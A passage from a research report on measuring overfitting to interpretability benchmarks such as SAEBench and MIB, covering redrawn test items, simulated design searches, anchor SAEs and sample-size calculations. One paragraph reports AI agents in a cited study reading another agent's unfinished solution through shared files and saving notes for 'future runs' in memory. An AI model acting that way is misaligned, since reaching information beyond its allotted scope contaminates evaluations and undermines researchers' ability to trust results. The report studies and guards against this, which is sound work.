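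| Search | Size of the search | Scores that guided it | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin | About two days | One artificial model | SAEBench, inconclusive |
| Kramár and colleagues | About 2,500 designs | Validation data, plus some long prompts | Test prompts, not fully separate in kind |
| Zou and colleagues | 324 runs of 100 experiments | Validation data | One hidden test per run |
| Askarbekuly and colleagues, second study | 7 to 22 experiments per run | 151 recordings | 107 hidden recordings |
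| Zhong and colleagues | 12 hours per run | Validation data where available | Hidden test data |
| Wen and colleagues | 800 agent-hours | Test data, with unlimited submissions | Other datasets and a production model |
| Chen and colleagues | 44 to 221 methods per fault | Three to five benchmarks | Hidden benchmark, then an audit |

Software that runs such searches is also starting to include separate final tests. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks, before the research begins, whether the search and the final evaluation use different data.

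Of these searches, only Chanin's designed SAEs, so the gaps found in the others can't be applied directly to SAEBench. Those searches still suggest that an automated search can produce real improvements and inflated scores at the same time.

### What changes when the designer is an agent?

An agent can test many more designs than human researchers, but this increases overfitting only slowly when the designs don't depend on earlier scores. Going from 100 equally good designs to 2,500 raises the amount that luck is expected to add to the top score from 2.5 to about 3.5 standard deviations. The greater danger is that an agent bases each design on the scores of all the earlier ones. Zrnic and Hardt explain the mild overfitting of human researchers partly by forgetting, but an agent that rereads its reports before every experiment forgets very little.

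Agents also tend to search narrowly. Chanin had to push Claude to try ideas unlike its first successes. Zhong and colleagues found that agents often discovered something useful in the first hour and then spent the rest of the run adjusting its seeds and learning rates. Late in such a run, the real differences between variants are probably small, so luck determines more of the choices between them. However, because the variants are similar, there is a limit to how much luck can raise the best score.

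Agents have made research labor cheaper, but testing an SAE on a language model is still expensive. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent's use of the language model, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Wen and colleagues spent about $22 per agent-hour including computing, or $18,000 in total. At Chanin's estimate of $1,000 or more per change, a careful search through 100 changes to an SAE would cost at least $100,000. Scoring each change once with one seed would be cheaper and let a search try many more ideas, but its choices would depend much more on noise. Chanin doubted that the SynthSAEBench search would have gone as well if Claude had needed to train SAEs on a language model and run SAEBench.

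Automation also makes it possible to keep a full record. In the study by Askarbekuly and colleagues, the agents saved the code before every experiment, then logged the score and whether they kept the change. Anyone can therefore rerun any version and count the trials, including the failures that a human designer would probably leave out of a paper.

With such a record, the limits based on counting bits become usable. Suppose an agent tries 2,500 changes on a benchmark with 1,000 yes-or-no items, learns only whether to keep each change, and keeps at most five. There are about $8 \times 10^{14}$ possible histories, or roughly 50 bits. With 95% confidence, the final accuracy is then at most 0.14 too high. The limit for 100 changes was 0.10, so 25 times as many trials raise it by less than half. The calculation fails if the agent sees exact scores, as it did in all the searches above.

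A log can also miss some of the information that reached the agent. Two of the ideas in Chanin's experiment were options in a code repository from earlier SAE research, and Chanin changed the list of ideas by hand during the search. In the study by Askarbekuly and colleagues, one Codex run read another agent's unfinished solution through shared version-control files, and Claude twice saved notes for "future runs" in its long-term memory. The researchers discarded the affected Codex run and isolated later ones. Isolating an agent from its training data is harder. A language model trained after SAEBench's release may already have learned which designs score well on it, and no log of the search would record that.

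## How could overfitting to an interpretability benchmark be measured directly?

The most direct test would be to build new versions of SAEBench's labelled tasks, score existing SAEs on both the old and new tasks, and check whether scores drop more for designs tuned on the benchmark than for older designs. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The closest data come from MIB, which benchmarks other interpretability methods and keeps some of its test items private, but too few people have competed on it for the results to show much.

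### Rebuilding the tasks

Sparse probing is the easiest part of SAEBench to rebuild, because Karvonen and colleagues describe the procedure in detail. They took groups of up to five classes, such as professions, from five datasets and turned each class into a yes-or-no task with at least 20% positive examples. They cut every text to 128 tokens and skipped the first 150 characters of each GitHub file, which often contain a licence notice.

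Experimenters could follow the same steps with different material, and the choice of material determines which kinds of fitting they can detect.

| New material | Fitting it could reveal | Likely distribution gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unused texts for the same classes | To particular texts | Almost none |
| Other classes from the same datasets | To particular texts or concepts | Modest |
| Other datasets | To texts, concepts or the quirks of a source | Large |

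Karvonen and colleagues sampled their examples from larger collections. Where enough texts are left over, a new random sample differs from the old one only by chance, an advantage that the ImageNet replication lacked. The old sample has to consist of the exact examples that designers used. If the evaluation's random seed also determines which texts it draws, an even simpler test is to compare scores under the default seed with scores under seeds that nobody has used for tuning.

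New test data is harder to draw for other parts of SAEBench. The absorption metric already uses every token in the model's vocabulary that consists of English letters, so none are left for a new test of the same model. For RAVEL, Karvonen and colleagues kept the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the language model was most accurate, so the remaining ones would be harder. For unlearning, they found only one existing test set on which Gemma-2-2B did well enough.

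### Separating reuse from difficulty

A drop in score on new tasks could simply mean that the new tasks are harder. Older designs help to separate the two explanations, because a harder task affects every SAE, while only designs that someone tuned on the benchmark can have adapted to it. The estimate of the adaptivity gap is therefore

$$(\text{old} - \text{new})_{\text{tuned}} - (\text{old} - \text{new})_{\text{older}}.$$

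Suppose the tuned designs' average score falls from 0.80 to 0.76 and the older designs' from 0.77 to 0.75. The drop of 0.02 that both groups share is the distribution gap. The tuned designs lose another 0.02, which is the adaptivity gap, and this shrinks their lead from 0.03 to 0.01.

This works only if harder tasks would lower both groups' accuracy by the same amount. If Matryoshka SAEs suit broad concepts, for example, a new set with narrower ones would lower their accuracy more. The assumption matters much less with unused texts for the same classes, since their distribution is almost the same as that of the original texts. With new classes or datasets, experimenters should at least convert the accuracies to the difficulty scale from the ImageNet comparison, so that SAEs near the accuracy ceiling don't appear to lose less.

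The cleanest SAEs for the older group are those in Gemma Scope, a collection that Google released in August 2024, before SAEBench existed. Six of the seven designs that Karvonen and colleagues used are also older than the benchmark, but the team trained these SAEs themselves and improved the ReLU ones after seeing scores from the beta version. However, their SAEs were all trained on the same text in the same order, which removes one source of noise. Matryoshka SAEs are a borderline case because the design and the benchmark appeared at about the same time and shared some developers. BeFOND and the other designs from late 2025 and 2026 belong in the tuned group.

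A date is only a rough measure of tuning. The number of times each designer ran the benchmark would be a better one, because a real adaptivity gap should grow with that number, but designers rarely publish it.

Compute is unlikely to be the obstacle. At three minutes per run, scoring 200 SAEs on both sets with five seeds would take about 100 hours on one consumer graphics card.

### What the pattern of new scores would mean

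Plotting each SAE's new score against its old one would give a rough line, as it did for ImageNet. A designer choosing between SAEs would mostly care whether their ranking had changed, while someone quoting a score as a measure of quality would also care how much the scores had changed.

| Pattern | Possible causes | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Every SAE drops by about the same amount | Harder tasks, or equal overfitting in every design | Gemma Scope SAEs should drop too if the tasks are harder |
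| Slope below 1, so that high scorers lose more | Overfitting, noise in the old scores, or a narrower range of difficulty | Rescore the old set under new seeds and compare the groups |
| Slope above 1 | Differences in difficulty | Convert to the difficulty scale |
| Tuned designs fall below older ones | Overfitting, or new tasks that suit the older designs | Repeat with unused texts for the same classes |
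| Close competitors swap places | Chance | Compare with the swaps between two random halves of the new set |

A slope below 1 is the easiest of these to misread. Noise in the old scores flattens the line even if nobody has tuned anything, because the SAEs with the highest old scores were partly lucky and lose that luck on the new set. The expected slope is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}.$$

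If the SAEs' true scores on one-latent sparse probing have a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise of 0.009 that Chanin found would by itself reduce the slope from 1 to about 0.55. For the 113-task version, with noise of 0.001, the slope would be 0.99. Experimenters would therefore need to average the original metric over several seeds before they could learn anything from its slope.

### How many new tasks would be enough?

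The following calculation is illustrative, because nobody has published the spread that it depends on. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation, from one task to another, of one design's measured lead over another. If the old set has $m$ tasks and the new one has $n$ different tasks, all independent, the shrinkage in the average lead has a standard error of

$$\tau\sqrt{\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}}.$$

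For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level, the gap has to be 2.8 times this standard error. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{1}{(\text{gap}/2.8\tau)^2 - 1/m}.$$

With $\tau = 0.05$, a gap of 0.02 and the 113 tasks of sae-probes, experimenters would need about 87 new tasks. With the original 35 tasks, the denominator is negative, so no number of new tasks would be enough.

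| Spread of the lead across tasks ($\tau$) | New tasks to detect 0.02, with 113 old tasks | New tasks to detect 0.02, with 35 old tasks | New tasks to detect 0.01, with 113 old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 21 | 36 | 189 |
| 0.04 | 44 | 305 | Impossible |
| 0.05 | 87 | Impossible | Impossible |

The number of old tasks limits how small a gap can be detected, and nobody can enlarge that set after the fact. Unlimited new tasks would measure the lead on concepts in general perfectly, but the lead on the old tasks would still depend on which concepts Karvonen and colleagues happened to pick. Even with unlimited new tasks, the smallest detectable gap is about 0.024 with 35 old tasks and 0.013 with 113.

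These figures are optimistic because they treat all tasks as independent. If the 113 tasks are equivalent to only about 30 independent ones, as in the earlier estimate, a gap of 0.02 is undetectable with them too when $\tau$ is 0.05. Comparing groups of designs would help somewhat, since individual designs' peculiarities partly average out.

Using new texts for the old classes avoids most of this problem. Each task serves as its own control, so the variation between concepts cancels and the main obstacle is evaluation noise. Comparing two designs on two sets requires four scores. If each has Chanin's noise of 0.009, the estimated gap has a standard deviation of 0.018, and about seven runs of every evaluation would be enough to detect a gap of 0.02. On the five-latent version, one run would be enough. However, this test can't detect overfitting to the 35 concepts, which is probably the more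 serious risk for anyone who wants to use SAEs on other concepts.

The new texts are a sensible place to start. A clear gap on them would establish that adaptive overfitting occurs, while a gap near zero would leave overfitting to the concepts as the remaining possibility.

### Simulated designers

The redraw experiment would measure overfitting in designs that already exist, but not how it grows with the number of trials. To measure that growth, experimenters could run the design loop themselves on artificial data, where they can make as many fresh test sets as they like.

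Part of the machinery exists. In the audit, Chanin built 92 probing tasks on SynthSAEBench, such as recognising whether one feature or a combination of two or three is present. Every new task seed draws a fresh pool of 60,000 activations and picks new features to ask about. Chanin used three seeds to check the metrics, and nobody had searched for designs against any of them. The experiment could run as follows:

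1. Fix one artificial model and one task seed as the "public" benchmark.
2. Let a program or an AI agent repeatedly change an SAE's design, train it, read the score and keep the change if the score rises. Stop after 10, 100 or 1,000 trials.
3. Retrain the winning design from new starting weights, so that a lucky training run doesn't count as a better design.
4. Score it on new tasks from the same model, on models with new random features but the same settings, and on models with different settings.
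5. Repeat the whole search many times, because a single search could be lucky or unlucky.

A drop in performance on new tasks or new random features would indicate adaptive overfitting, while a further drop on models with different settings would be a distribution gap. Since the true features are known, the experimenters could also check whether the design had become better at finding them. At 20 minutes per SAE, twenty searches of 100 trials each would take about 28 days on one graphics card, so the 1,000-trial version would need several cards or a smaller model.

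The search also needs a control in which no design is better than another. The simplest control varies only the starting weights, so any improvement is luck. The best score should then be about 1.5 standard deviations above average after 10 trials, 2.5 after 100 and 3.2 after 1,000. Chanin's four Matryoshka variants came close to such a control on a real language model, but they may differ slightly in quality.

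Varying the starting weights can't show how small gains accumulate, because the luck of one run doesn't carry over to the next. A harder control would use settings that help some features and harm others equally. For example, each of 100 switches could make training give more weight to a random half of the features and less to the rest. No switch would help on average across all features, but each would slightly raise or lower the average score on the 92 fixed tasks. If a switch typically changes a task's accuracy by half a point, a designer with noise-free scores could set every switch to the better position and gain about 4 points on those tasks, but nothing on new ones. With noise of 0.1 points in each score, the designer would often choose the wrong position, and the false gain would be only about 1.4 points.

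The main result would be a plot of false gain against the number of trials. If the curve stays close to the one for lucky starting weights, a benchmark can remain useful after a great many trials. If it keeps rising roughly with the square root of the number of trials, designers are accumulating choices that fit accidental features of the benchmark. The result would apply only to the simulated designer and the artificial tasks, and a human designer with good intuitions might do better or worse.

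### MIB's public and private test sets

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that, unlike SAEBench, has a private test set as well as a public one. Developers find and tune their methods on training and validation data and can use the public test set for quick checks. To get an official score, they upload their results to a leaderboard, which runs the private test.

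MIB can't rank SAE designs, because it tests ready-made SAEs only as one of several ways to describe activations. (They did no better than the raw entries of the activation.) One of its two tracks is about locating a concept, such as the carried 1 in an addition, in a model's activations. The other is about finding circuits, meaning small sets of a model's components and connections that can do a task by themselves. It scores a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ by its faithfulness,

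$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer and $\varnothing$ stands for the model with every component disabled. A circuit that behaves like the whole model scores 1. The leaderboard combines circuits of many sizes into two numbers. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so higher is better, and it can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out components that hurt performance. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better.

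Mueller and colleagues warn in a footnote that studying the same tasks "can lead to hill-climbing on narrow distributions". Two of their tasks, arithmetic and indirect object identification, were already popular among interpretability researchers. In indirect object identification, a model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave an apple to someone, and has to answer "Mary". Mueller and colleagues also added two kinds of multiple-choice question that the field had rarely studied.

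The indirect-object task divides 43 sentence templates, 166 first names and several hundred objects and places into four separate groups, one for each data split. A method that relies on particular names or templates from the public data should do worse on the private test. This makes the test stricter than a random split, but a less clean measure of reuse. Some of the public names and templates come from an earlier dataset, while ChatGPT generated the additional private material, so the two sets may differ slightly in kind. If the groups are about equal in size, the 1,000 private sentences come from only about 11 templates.

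Mueller and colleagues scored their baseline methods on both test sets, and these scores provide the untuned comparison for a before-and-after test. For EAP-IG-inputs, a fast method that uses gradients to estimate each connection's importance, CPR changed by at most 0.17 between the two sets on the indirect-object, arithmetic and easy science tasks. On GPT-2, for example, it went from 1.85 to 1.89. But on the harder science questions it fell from 0.98 to 0.31, close to the 0.25 of a random circuit. Three related methods fell by similar or smaller amounts on the same questions.

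Mueller and colleagues don't explain this fall. Repeated tuning can't be the cause, because the methods were standard and the benchmark was new. CMD hardly changed on the same questions, which may point to an error in the CPR evaluation. However, the two scores use differently chosen circuits, so they could in principle diverge. Anyone who saw only a competitor's score fall from 0.98 to 0.31 would suspect overfitting.

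Some private sets are also very small. The colour questions, which test whether a model can handle the multiple-choice format, have 50 public and 50 private items. For a method with 80% accuracy, the difference between the public and private scores has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so overfitting would have to reach about 22 points for an 80% chance of detection. With 1,000 items in each set, it would have to reach only about 5 points.

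### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

The first organised competition on MIB was a shared task at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and one team entered two for locating concepts. Many entries covered only a few of the available models and tasks.

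The baseline scores in their results tables match MIB's public scores, although the captions refer to the private test set. Close comparisons therefore need care. On the indirect-object task with the Qwen model, two entries with a CPR of 1.71 appear to beat EAP-IG-inputs at 1.63, but EAP-IG-inputs scored 1.73 on the private test set.

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) published both public and private scores for their three entries. The first averages the importance scores from three existing methods. The second uses a fast method's scores as the starting point for a slower, more precise method. The third, a hybrid, averages all four sets of scores. The table shows each entry's lead in CPR over EAP-IG-inputs, averaged over three combinations of model and task.

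| Entry | Lead on the public set | Lead on the private set |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three methods | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Fast method followed by a slower one | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Hybrid | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The hybrid won on CPR and kept its lead. The average of three methods lost its lead, almost entirely because of the colour questions, where its score fell from 0.99 to 0.79 on just 50 items. Its lead hardly changed on the other two combinations. Mondorf and colleagues warn that they couldn't exactly reproduce the public baseline scores, which they copied from Mueller and colleagues, so the public leads are less certain than the private ones.

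There is little sign of overfitting here, but there was also little reason to expect any, because Mondorf and colleagues chose their settings on the validation data, as the rules intended. Their choices were therefore still fairly independent of the public test set. For the slower method, they searched a grid of about 17,500 combinations. Any adaptation would have been to the validation set, but they don't report validation scores.

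Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in another *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper, do report them. They tried to improve how connections are chosen once each has an importance score, for example by dropping those whose scores change sign between samples of the data. They picked the best combination on the validation sets, then compared it with the usual procedure on the public test sets.

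| Model and task | Lead in CPR on validation data | Lead in CPR on the public test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Qwen, indirect object | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Gemma, indirect object | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| Qwen, colour questions | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Gemma, colour questions | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Gemma, easy science | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The lead of Nikankin and colleagues' method over the usual procedure shrank in all six cases. The data changed in the same way for both, so a general increase in difficulty doesn't explain the loss. Selection on the validation data would produce this pattern, and the average lead on CMD also disappeared. However, Nikankin and colleagues chose between only a few combinations for CPR, which normally limits how much luck can inflate the best score. The new names and templates in the indirect-object test may also have hurt their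 method more than the usual one. The six cases share models and tasks, so they count as fewer than six independent results.

Their private scores aren't enough to establish whether overfitting occurred. On GPT-2, their CPR was 2.51 on the public set and 1.89 on the private one, but most of that difference probably comes from how the two groups ran the evaluation. Their own run of the usual procedure scored 2.49 on the public set, where Mueller and colleagues had reported 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. The private entry also combined the improvements differently.

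Adaptive overfitting requires many rounds of feedback, which a handful of entries to a benchmark released the same year can't have provided. With so few methods, chance variation on a 50-item test is as large as any adaptivity gap the shared task could have revealed. Roelofs and colleagues, by contrast, had at least 1,000 submissions for each Kaggle competition they studied.

The evidence is even thinner for the track on locating concepts, which is closer to what SAEs do. The track's only team improved on the best baseline by up to 12 percentage points on RAVEL. For RAVEL, MIB lists a single test set of 1,000 items instead of a public and a private one. Arad and colleagues caution that one of the team's methods is flexible enough to find concepts that the language model doesn't use. A private test set wouldn't expose that problem, because the method could find the same spurious concepts in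 new examples.

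## How much would freshly generated test items help?

A design can't have adapted to test items that didn't exist when its designer finished it. Suppose a designer tunes an SAE on SAEBench for a year and freezes the design, and then someone draws 1,000 new biographies. Hoeffding's inequality applies again to the design's score on the new biographies, because the design was fixed before they were drawn. Any part of the old score that came from accidents of the old biographies won't carry over to the new one.

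This protection ends once the designer uses the new scores to choose the next change, because the new biographies then shape the design just as the old ones did. Strict protection would need new items for every round, which makes each round's score less precise when the total number of items is fixed. With 10,000 yes-or-no items in a single test, a frozen design's score is within 0.014 of its true accuracy with 95% confidence. If experimenters split those items into ten rounds of 1,000, the margin in each round is 0.043.

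### Ways to make new items

The easiest method is to put new names and objects into an existing template. An experimenter could fill "[Name] moved to [city] to work as a nurse" with names that no earlier test used, much as MIB's private test does with its own sentences. This would expose a design that suits particular names, but not one that suits short sentences about jobs, because the template stays the same.

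New test items for RAVEL would need new entities, such as cities that SAEBench left out, or new attributes, such as the river a city stands on. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) automatically compares two snapshots of Wikidata, a public database, and writes questions about facts that appear only in the later one. But RAVEL works only with facts the language model can recall correctly. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024, correctly answered 17% of the questions about facts added in late 2021 and only 3% of those about facts added in mid-2025. For Gemma-2-2B, also from 2024, experimenters would therefore have to use the older, harder facts that SAEBench left out.

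A language model can also write examples of new concepts, as GPT-4.1 did for CE-Bench. To choose subjects for its stories, Gulko and colleagues filtered 117 million Wikidata entries down to about 16,000 well-known ones, drew 1,000 at random and reviewed those by hand. Because of the random draw, a result on these subjects gives some evidence about the whole list of 16,000. SAEBench's concepts were not drawn at random, so results on them don't support a similar inference.

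Newly published text has human authors and often comes with human labels. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) generates questions from recent news articles. For sparse probing, an experimenter could instead take this month's articles and use each article's newspaper section as its label. The language model doesn't need to know about the events, since the probe only has to recognise what a passage is about. But the mix of topics changes from month to month, so some distribution gap is likely.

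In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) get their labels by experiment. An AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a language model's replies to real users, then edits the prompt and reruns the model to see whether the behaviour changes. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Each investigation costs $1 to $2 and yields up to four labelled predictions. This test is closer than probing to what researchers want from an interpretability tool, because it measures whether the tool helps predict what the model will do. But an AI predictor did no better with SAEs than with the transcript alone, so the test is unlikely to distinguish between two similar SAE designs.

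With artificial data, experimenters can redraw the features themselves. The software by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso picks random feature directions and then pushes them slightly apart. To make some features occur together, it draws correlated random numbers, one per feature, and switches on the features whose numbers exceed their thresholds. It also arranges 10,880 features in 128 trees, with four branches at each of three levels. Redrawing the directions with the same settings would reveal overfitting to the old directions. To detect overfitting to the settings, experimenters could change the correlations or deepen the trees. An SAE trained on the old directions is useless on new ones, so experimenters have to retrain every SAE after each redraw. A redraw therefore tests the architecture, unlike new text, which can test an existing SAE.

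| New items | Fitting the particular items | Selecting on evaluation noise | Fitting one model or layer | Measuring the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New names in a template | Exposes a fit to names, not to the template | Exposed | Remains | Remains |
| New RAVEL entities or attributes | Exposed | Exposed | Remains | Remains |
| Concepts written by a language model | Exposed, for texts and concepts | Exposed | Remains | Remains |
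| Newly published text | Exposed, for concepts too if the labels are new | Exposed | Remains | Remains |
| Measured behaviour in real conversations | Exposed | Exposed | Remains | Partly addressed |
| Redrawn artificial features | Exposed | Exposed | Partly addressed, for artificial models only | Addressed, for artificial data only |

Every method of retesting exposes luck in the earlier score, because that luck doesn't carry over to the new score, but rerunning the old items under new seeds takes fewer resources than generating new items.

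### What refreshed benchmarks have shown

Developers of language-model benchmarks refresh their questions mainly to prevent contamination, which matters little for SAEs trained without labels. But their experience with costs, difficulty and rankings is still useful.

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) replaces about a sixth of its questions at each update, using sources such as recent mathematics competitions and news articles. After two updates, the rank correlation between successive versions was above 0.997. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the second update replaced only 132 of 1,000 questions. The 40 models also differed widely, with open models ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, whereas competing SAE designs are often nearly tied.

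Replacing a sixth of the items removes only about a sixth of any overfitting. If tuning has added 0.03 to a design's score on the old items, about 0.025 remains after the replacement.

Average scores on LiveBench fell by about 1.2% over the two updates. Some of this drop is deliberate, because White and colleagues prefer to replace the oldest and easiest tasks. They limit the work by testing at most 50 models on 200 questions a month. The benchmark has also grown from its original 18 tasks. *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind claims of record performance, analyses 58 models on 21 LiveBench datasets.

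Replacing every question is a stricter test. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt a benchmark of questions about images, using AI agents to find recent pictures, write questions and check the answers. One refresh produced 5,900 questions in an hour or two for about $30. Across six models, the old and new overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.83. The correlation was 0.43 when the researchers treated each model's score on each task as a separate point. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the lower figure is a reason for SAE designers to be cautious when reporting a gain on a single metric.

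At that price of about half a cent per item, 100 new probing concepts with 5,000 examples each, as in SAEBench, would cost around $2,500. Labelled texts may cost a different amount from questions about images, and human checks would cost extra, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Generating new test items doesn't have to change a benchmark's difficulty. Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) generated 16,328 questions for *LiveXiv* from the figures and tables of 250 scientific papers, and found that the spread of difficulty stayed about the same in later versions. The ranking of models on *LiveXiv* differed from the rankings on older document and chart benchmarks, where two related models had placed more than four positions higher on average. Less contamination could explain the difference, but so could the change in the kind of question.

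### Habits and errors of the generator

Test items written by a language model also reflect that model's habits. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three leading models write texts in languages with little training data, translate them into English and judge the translations. On average, each model ranked first on its own benchmark, 0.26 to 0.55 ranks higher than on the other models' benchmarks. When an independent metric judged the translations, this advantage shrank to between 0.09 and 0.24 ranks. Each model's texts also resembled one another even when their topics differed, although the prompt had asked for variety. *Silencer* (2025) found self-bias in mathematics and language understanding too, though some models did worse on generated benchmarks.

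An SAE doesn't write text, so it can't benefit in quite the same way. But if a generator begins most of its nurse biographies with the same phrase, a latent for that phrase would be mistaken for a latent for nurses, and testing on new biographies from the same generator would repeat the mistake. Experimenters can reduce this risk by using several generators and having each one write both the positive and negative examples.

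Evidence is mixed on whether the choice of generator changes rankings. Shabtay and colleagues normally had GPT-4o write questions and Claude check them, and swapping the two roles left the ranking unchanged. When Liu and colleagues replaced GPT with Qwen models in much of their pipeline, Qwen3-VL rose from third place to first. This could be self-preference, since Qwen3-VL helped build the new items. But the older Qwen2.5-VL fell from first to third, so any advantage didn't extend to all Qwen models.

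Generated items also contain wrong labels. Liu and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that 96% of the answers were correct. If a share $q$ of yes-or-no test labels is wrong at random, a true accuracy $a$ becomes

$$a' = q + (1 - 2q)\,a.$$

If 4% of labels are wrong, a lead of 0.03 between two designs shrinks only slightly, to about 0.028. Systematic errors do more harm. If the generator labels every hospital worker a nurse, SAEs that make the same mistake will score better on the benchmark.

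A second model can catch some errors. In a trial by Shabtay and colleagues, this check reduced the share of wrong answers by 38.5% and discarded about 6% of the valid questions. They also verified 1,000 questions by hand, 500 about figures and 500 about tables. On these, each model's score differed from its score on the full set by a little over two points on average. Most of this difference is probably chance, because a random sample of 500 questions would shift a score by about 1.8 points on average.

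A new template may also test a different skill. In *The Wording Effect* (2026), the accuracy of eight language models varied by an average of 74.7 percentage points between valid phrasings of the same problems. Such a wide range probably comes from combining the best or worst phrasing of each problem, but smaller effects are common too. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that most models scored lower on paraphrased questions than on the originals. Both papers tested models that answer questions, and probes on SAE latents may react less to wording. Experimenters can check for this problem by writing several templates for each concept and scoring some well-understood SAEs on all of them. If the SAEs' ranking on one template differs from their ranking on the others by more than noise would explain, that template probably tests something else.

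### Linking two rounds with anchor SAEs

A score of 0.80 on new items can't be compared directly with 0.84 on old ones, because the new items may be harder. Psychometricians have the same problem when students sit different versions of an exam. One solution is to have some people take both versions, a design known as common-person equating (*Dual Optimal*, 2026). Experimenters could do the same for an interpretability benchmark by keeping a few anchor SAEs unchanged and scoring them in every round.

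The scores in this example are invented.

| SAE | Round 1 | Round 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor A | 0.74 | 0.70 | −0.04 |
| Anchor B | 0.78 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| Anchor C | 0.82 | 0.79 | −0.03 |
| Previous best design | 0.84 | 0.79 | −0.05 |
| New design | not yet built | 0.80 | |

The anchors' scores fell by 0.033 on average, which is the estimated increase in difficulty. Adding this to the new design's 0.80 gives 0.833 on the round 1 scale, so the new design seems slightly worse than the previous best, which scored 0.84. But on the same new items, the new design scores 0.01 higher than the previous best.

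The two comparisons disagree because the previous best's score fell by 0.05, which is 0.017 more than the anchors' scores did. The previous best may have been tuned to the round 1 items, or its old score may have been lucky. To find out which SAE is better, a designer should therefore use the paired comparison on the new items. The link is still useful for following progress over the years and for estimating how much tuning had inflated an old score. Because the three anchors' scores fell by different amounts, the link has a standard error of about 0.003 even without noise in the individual scores.

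Subtracting a constant works poorly near the accuracy ceiling, as it did for the ImageNet scores. Shabtay and colleagues instead use the Rasch model, a standard model in exam research that works much like the difficulty scale in that comparison. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the skill of the model being tested and $\beta$ is the difficulty of the item. A harder round then lowers the logarithm of everyone's odds, $\ln(P/(1-P))$, by the same amount. In the example, the anchors' average loss on this scale is 0.186, and the new design's linked score becomes 0.828 instead of 0.833. *GIM* (2026) uses a related model, which also allows some items to be more informative than others, to compare scores on public and private items.

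The reference models used to measure the difficulty of new items have to cover a useful range of skill. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) run nine reference models on new items, with 40 trials per item, and keep only the items that at least one of the nine passes between 20% and 80% of the time.

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) adds 200 new questions a month about recent financial facts and uses four older models to detect changes in difficulty. Between the first and last four months of one comparison, Gemini-3.8-Flash lost 10.1 points and the older models lost 3.9. The paper subtracts the older models' loss from Gemini's to correct for difficulty. But the older models scored close to 25% on four-option questions, so they were mostly guessing. Harder questions could hardly lower their scores further, so the subtraction may correct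 for too little of the change in difficulty.

Anchor SAEs should also predate the benchmark, as the Gemma Scope SAEs do. Anchors tuned on the old items would lose the advantage of that tuning in the new round. Linking the rounds through them would then overestimate the new items' difficulty and make later designs look too good.

Benchmark maintainers could instead keep some items in both rounds. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) links periods this way, giving more weight to items with more responses and dropping any whose estimates haven't settled. The drawback for SAEs is that designs may already have adapted to the repeated items.

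Unchanged SAEs are convenient anchors because anyone can store their weights and rerun them, whereas companies sometimes withdraw language models. Shabtay and colleagues saved money by rescoring only three to five of 19 models and predicting the rest. The plan for *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a programming benchmark, is to rerun every reported model at each six-monthly refresh. SAEBench's maintainers could easily do the same for sparse probing, which takes only minutes per SAE. The full suite would take about 16 days for 200 SAEs on one consumer graphics card, so rerunning a few anchors makes more sense there. When artificial data is redrawn, experimenters have to retrain the anchors, which adds training noise to the link.

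### More concepts or more examples?

New items can cover more concepts or provide more examples of each. Both reduce the sampling error, but only adding concepts averages out $\tau$, the variation in a design's true gain from one concept to another. A fixed total number of examples is therefore better spread over more concepts.

The earlier example had 35 concepts, $\tau$ was 4 percentage points, and 1,000 examples gave each concept's measured gain an error of 1.2 points. The standard error of the average gain is 0.71 points. Doubling the number of examples per concept reduces it to 0.69, while doubling the number of concepts reduces it to 0.50.

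A similar result holds for worst-case guarantees. In their statistical test, Li and colleagues group questions about the same fact and allow any dependence within a group. If the groups are equal in size, the bound from Hoeffding's inequality depends only on the number of groups. If the groups were SAEBench's concepts, adding more nurse biographies wouldn't improve the guarantee.

New concepts do have a fixed cost, because someone has to define each one and provide training examples for its probe. If a concept costs as much as $F$ test examples before testing begins, the most efficient number of test examples per concept is

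$$n = \frac{\sqrt{vF}}{\tau},$$

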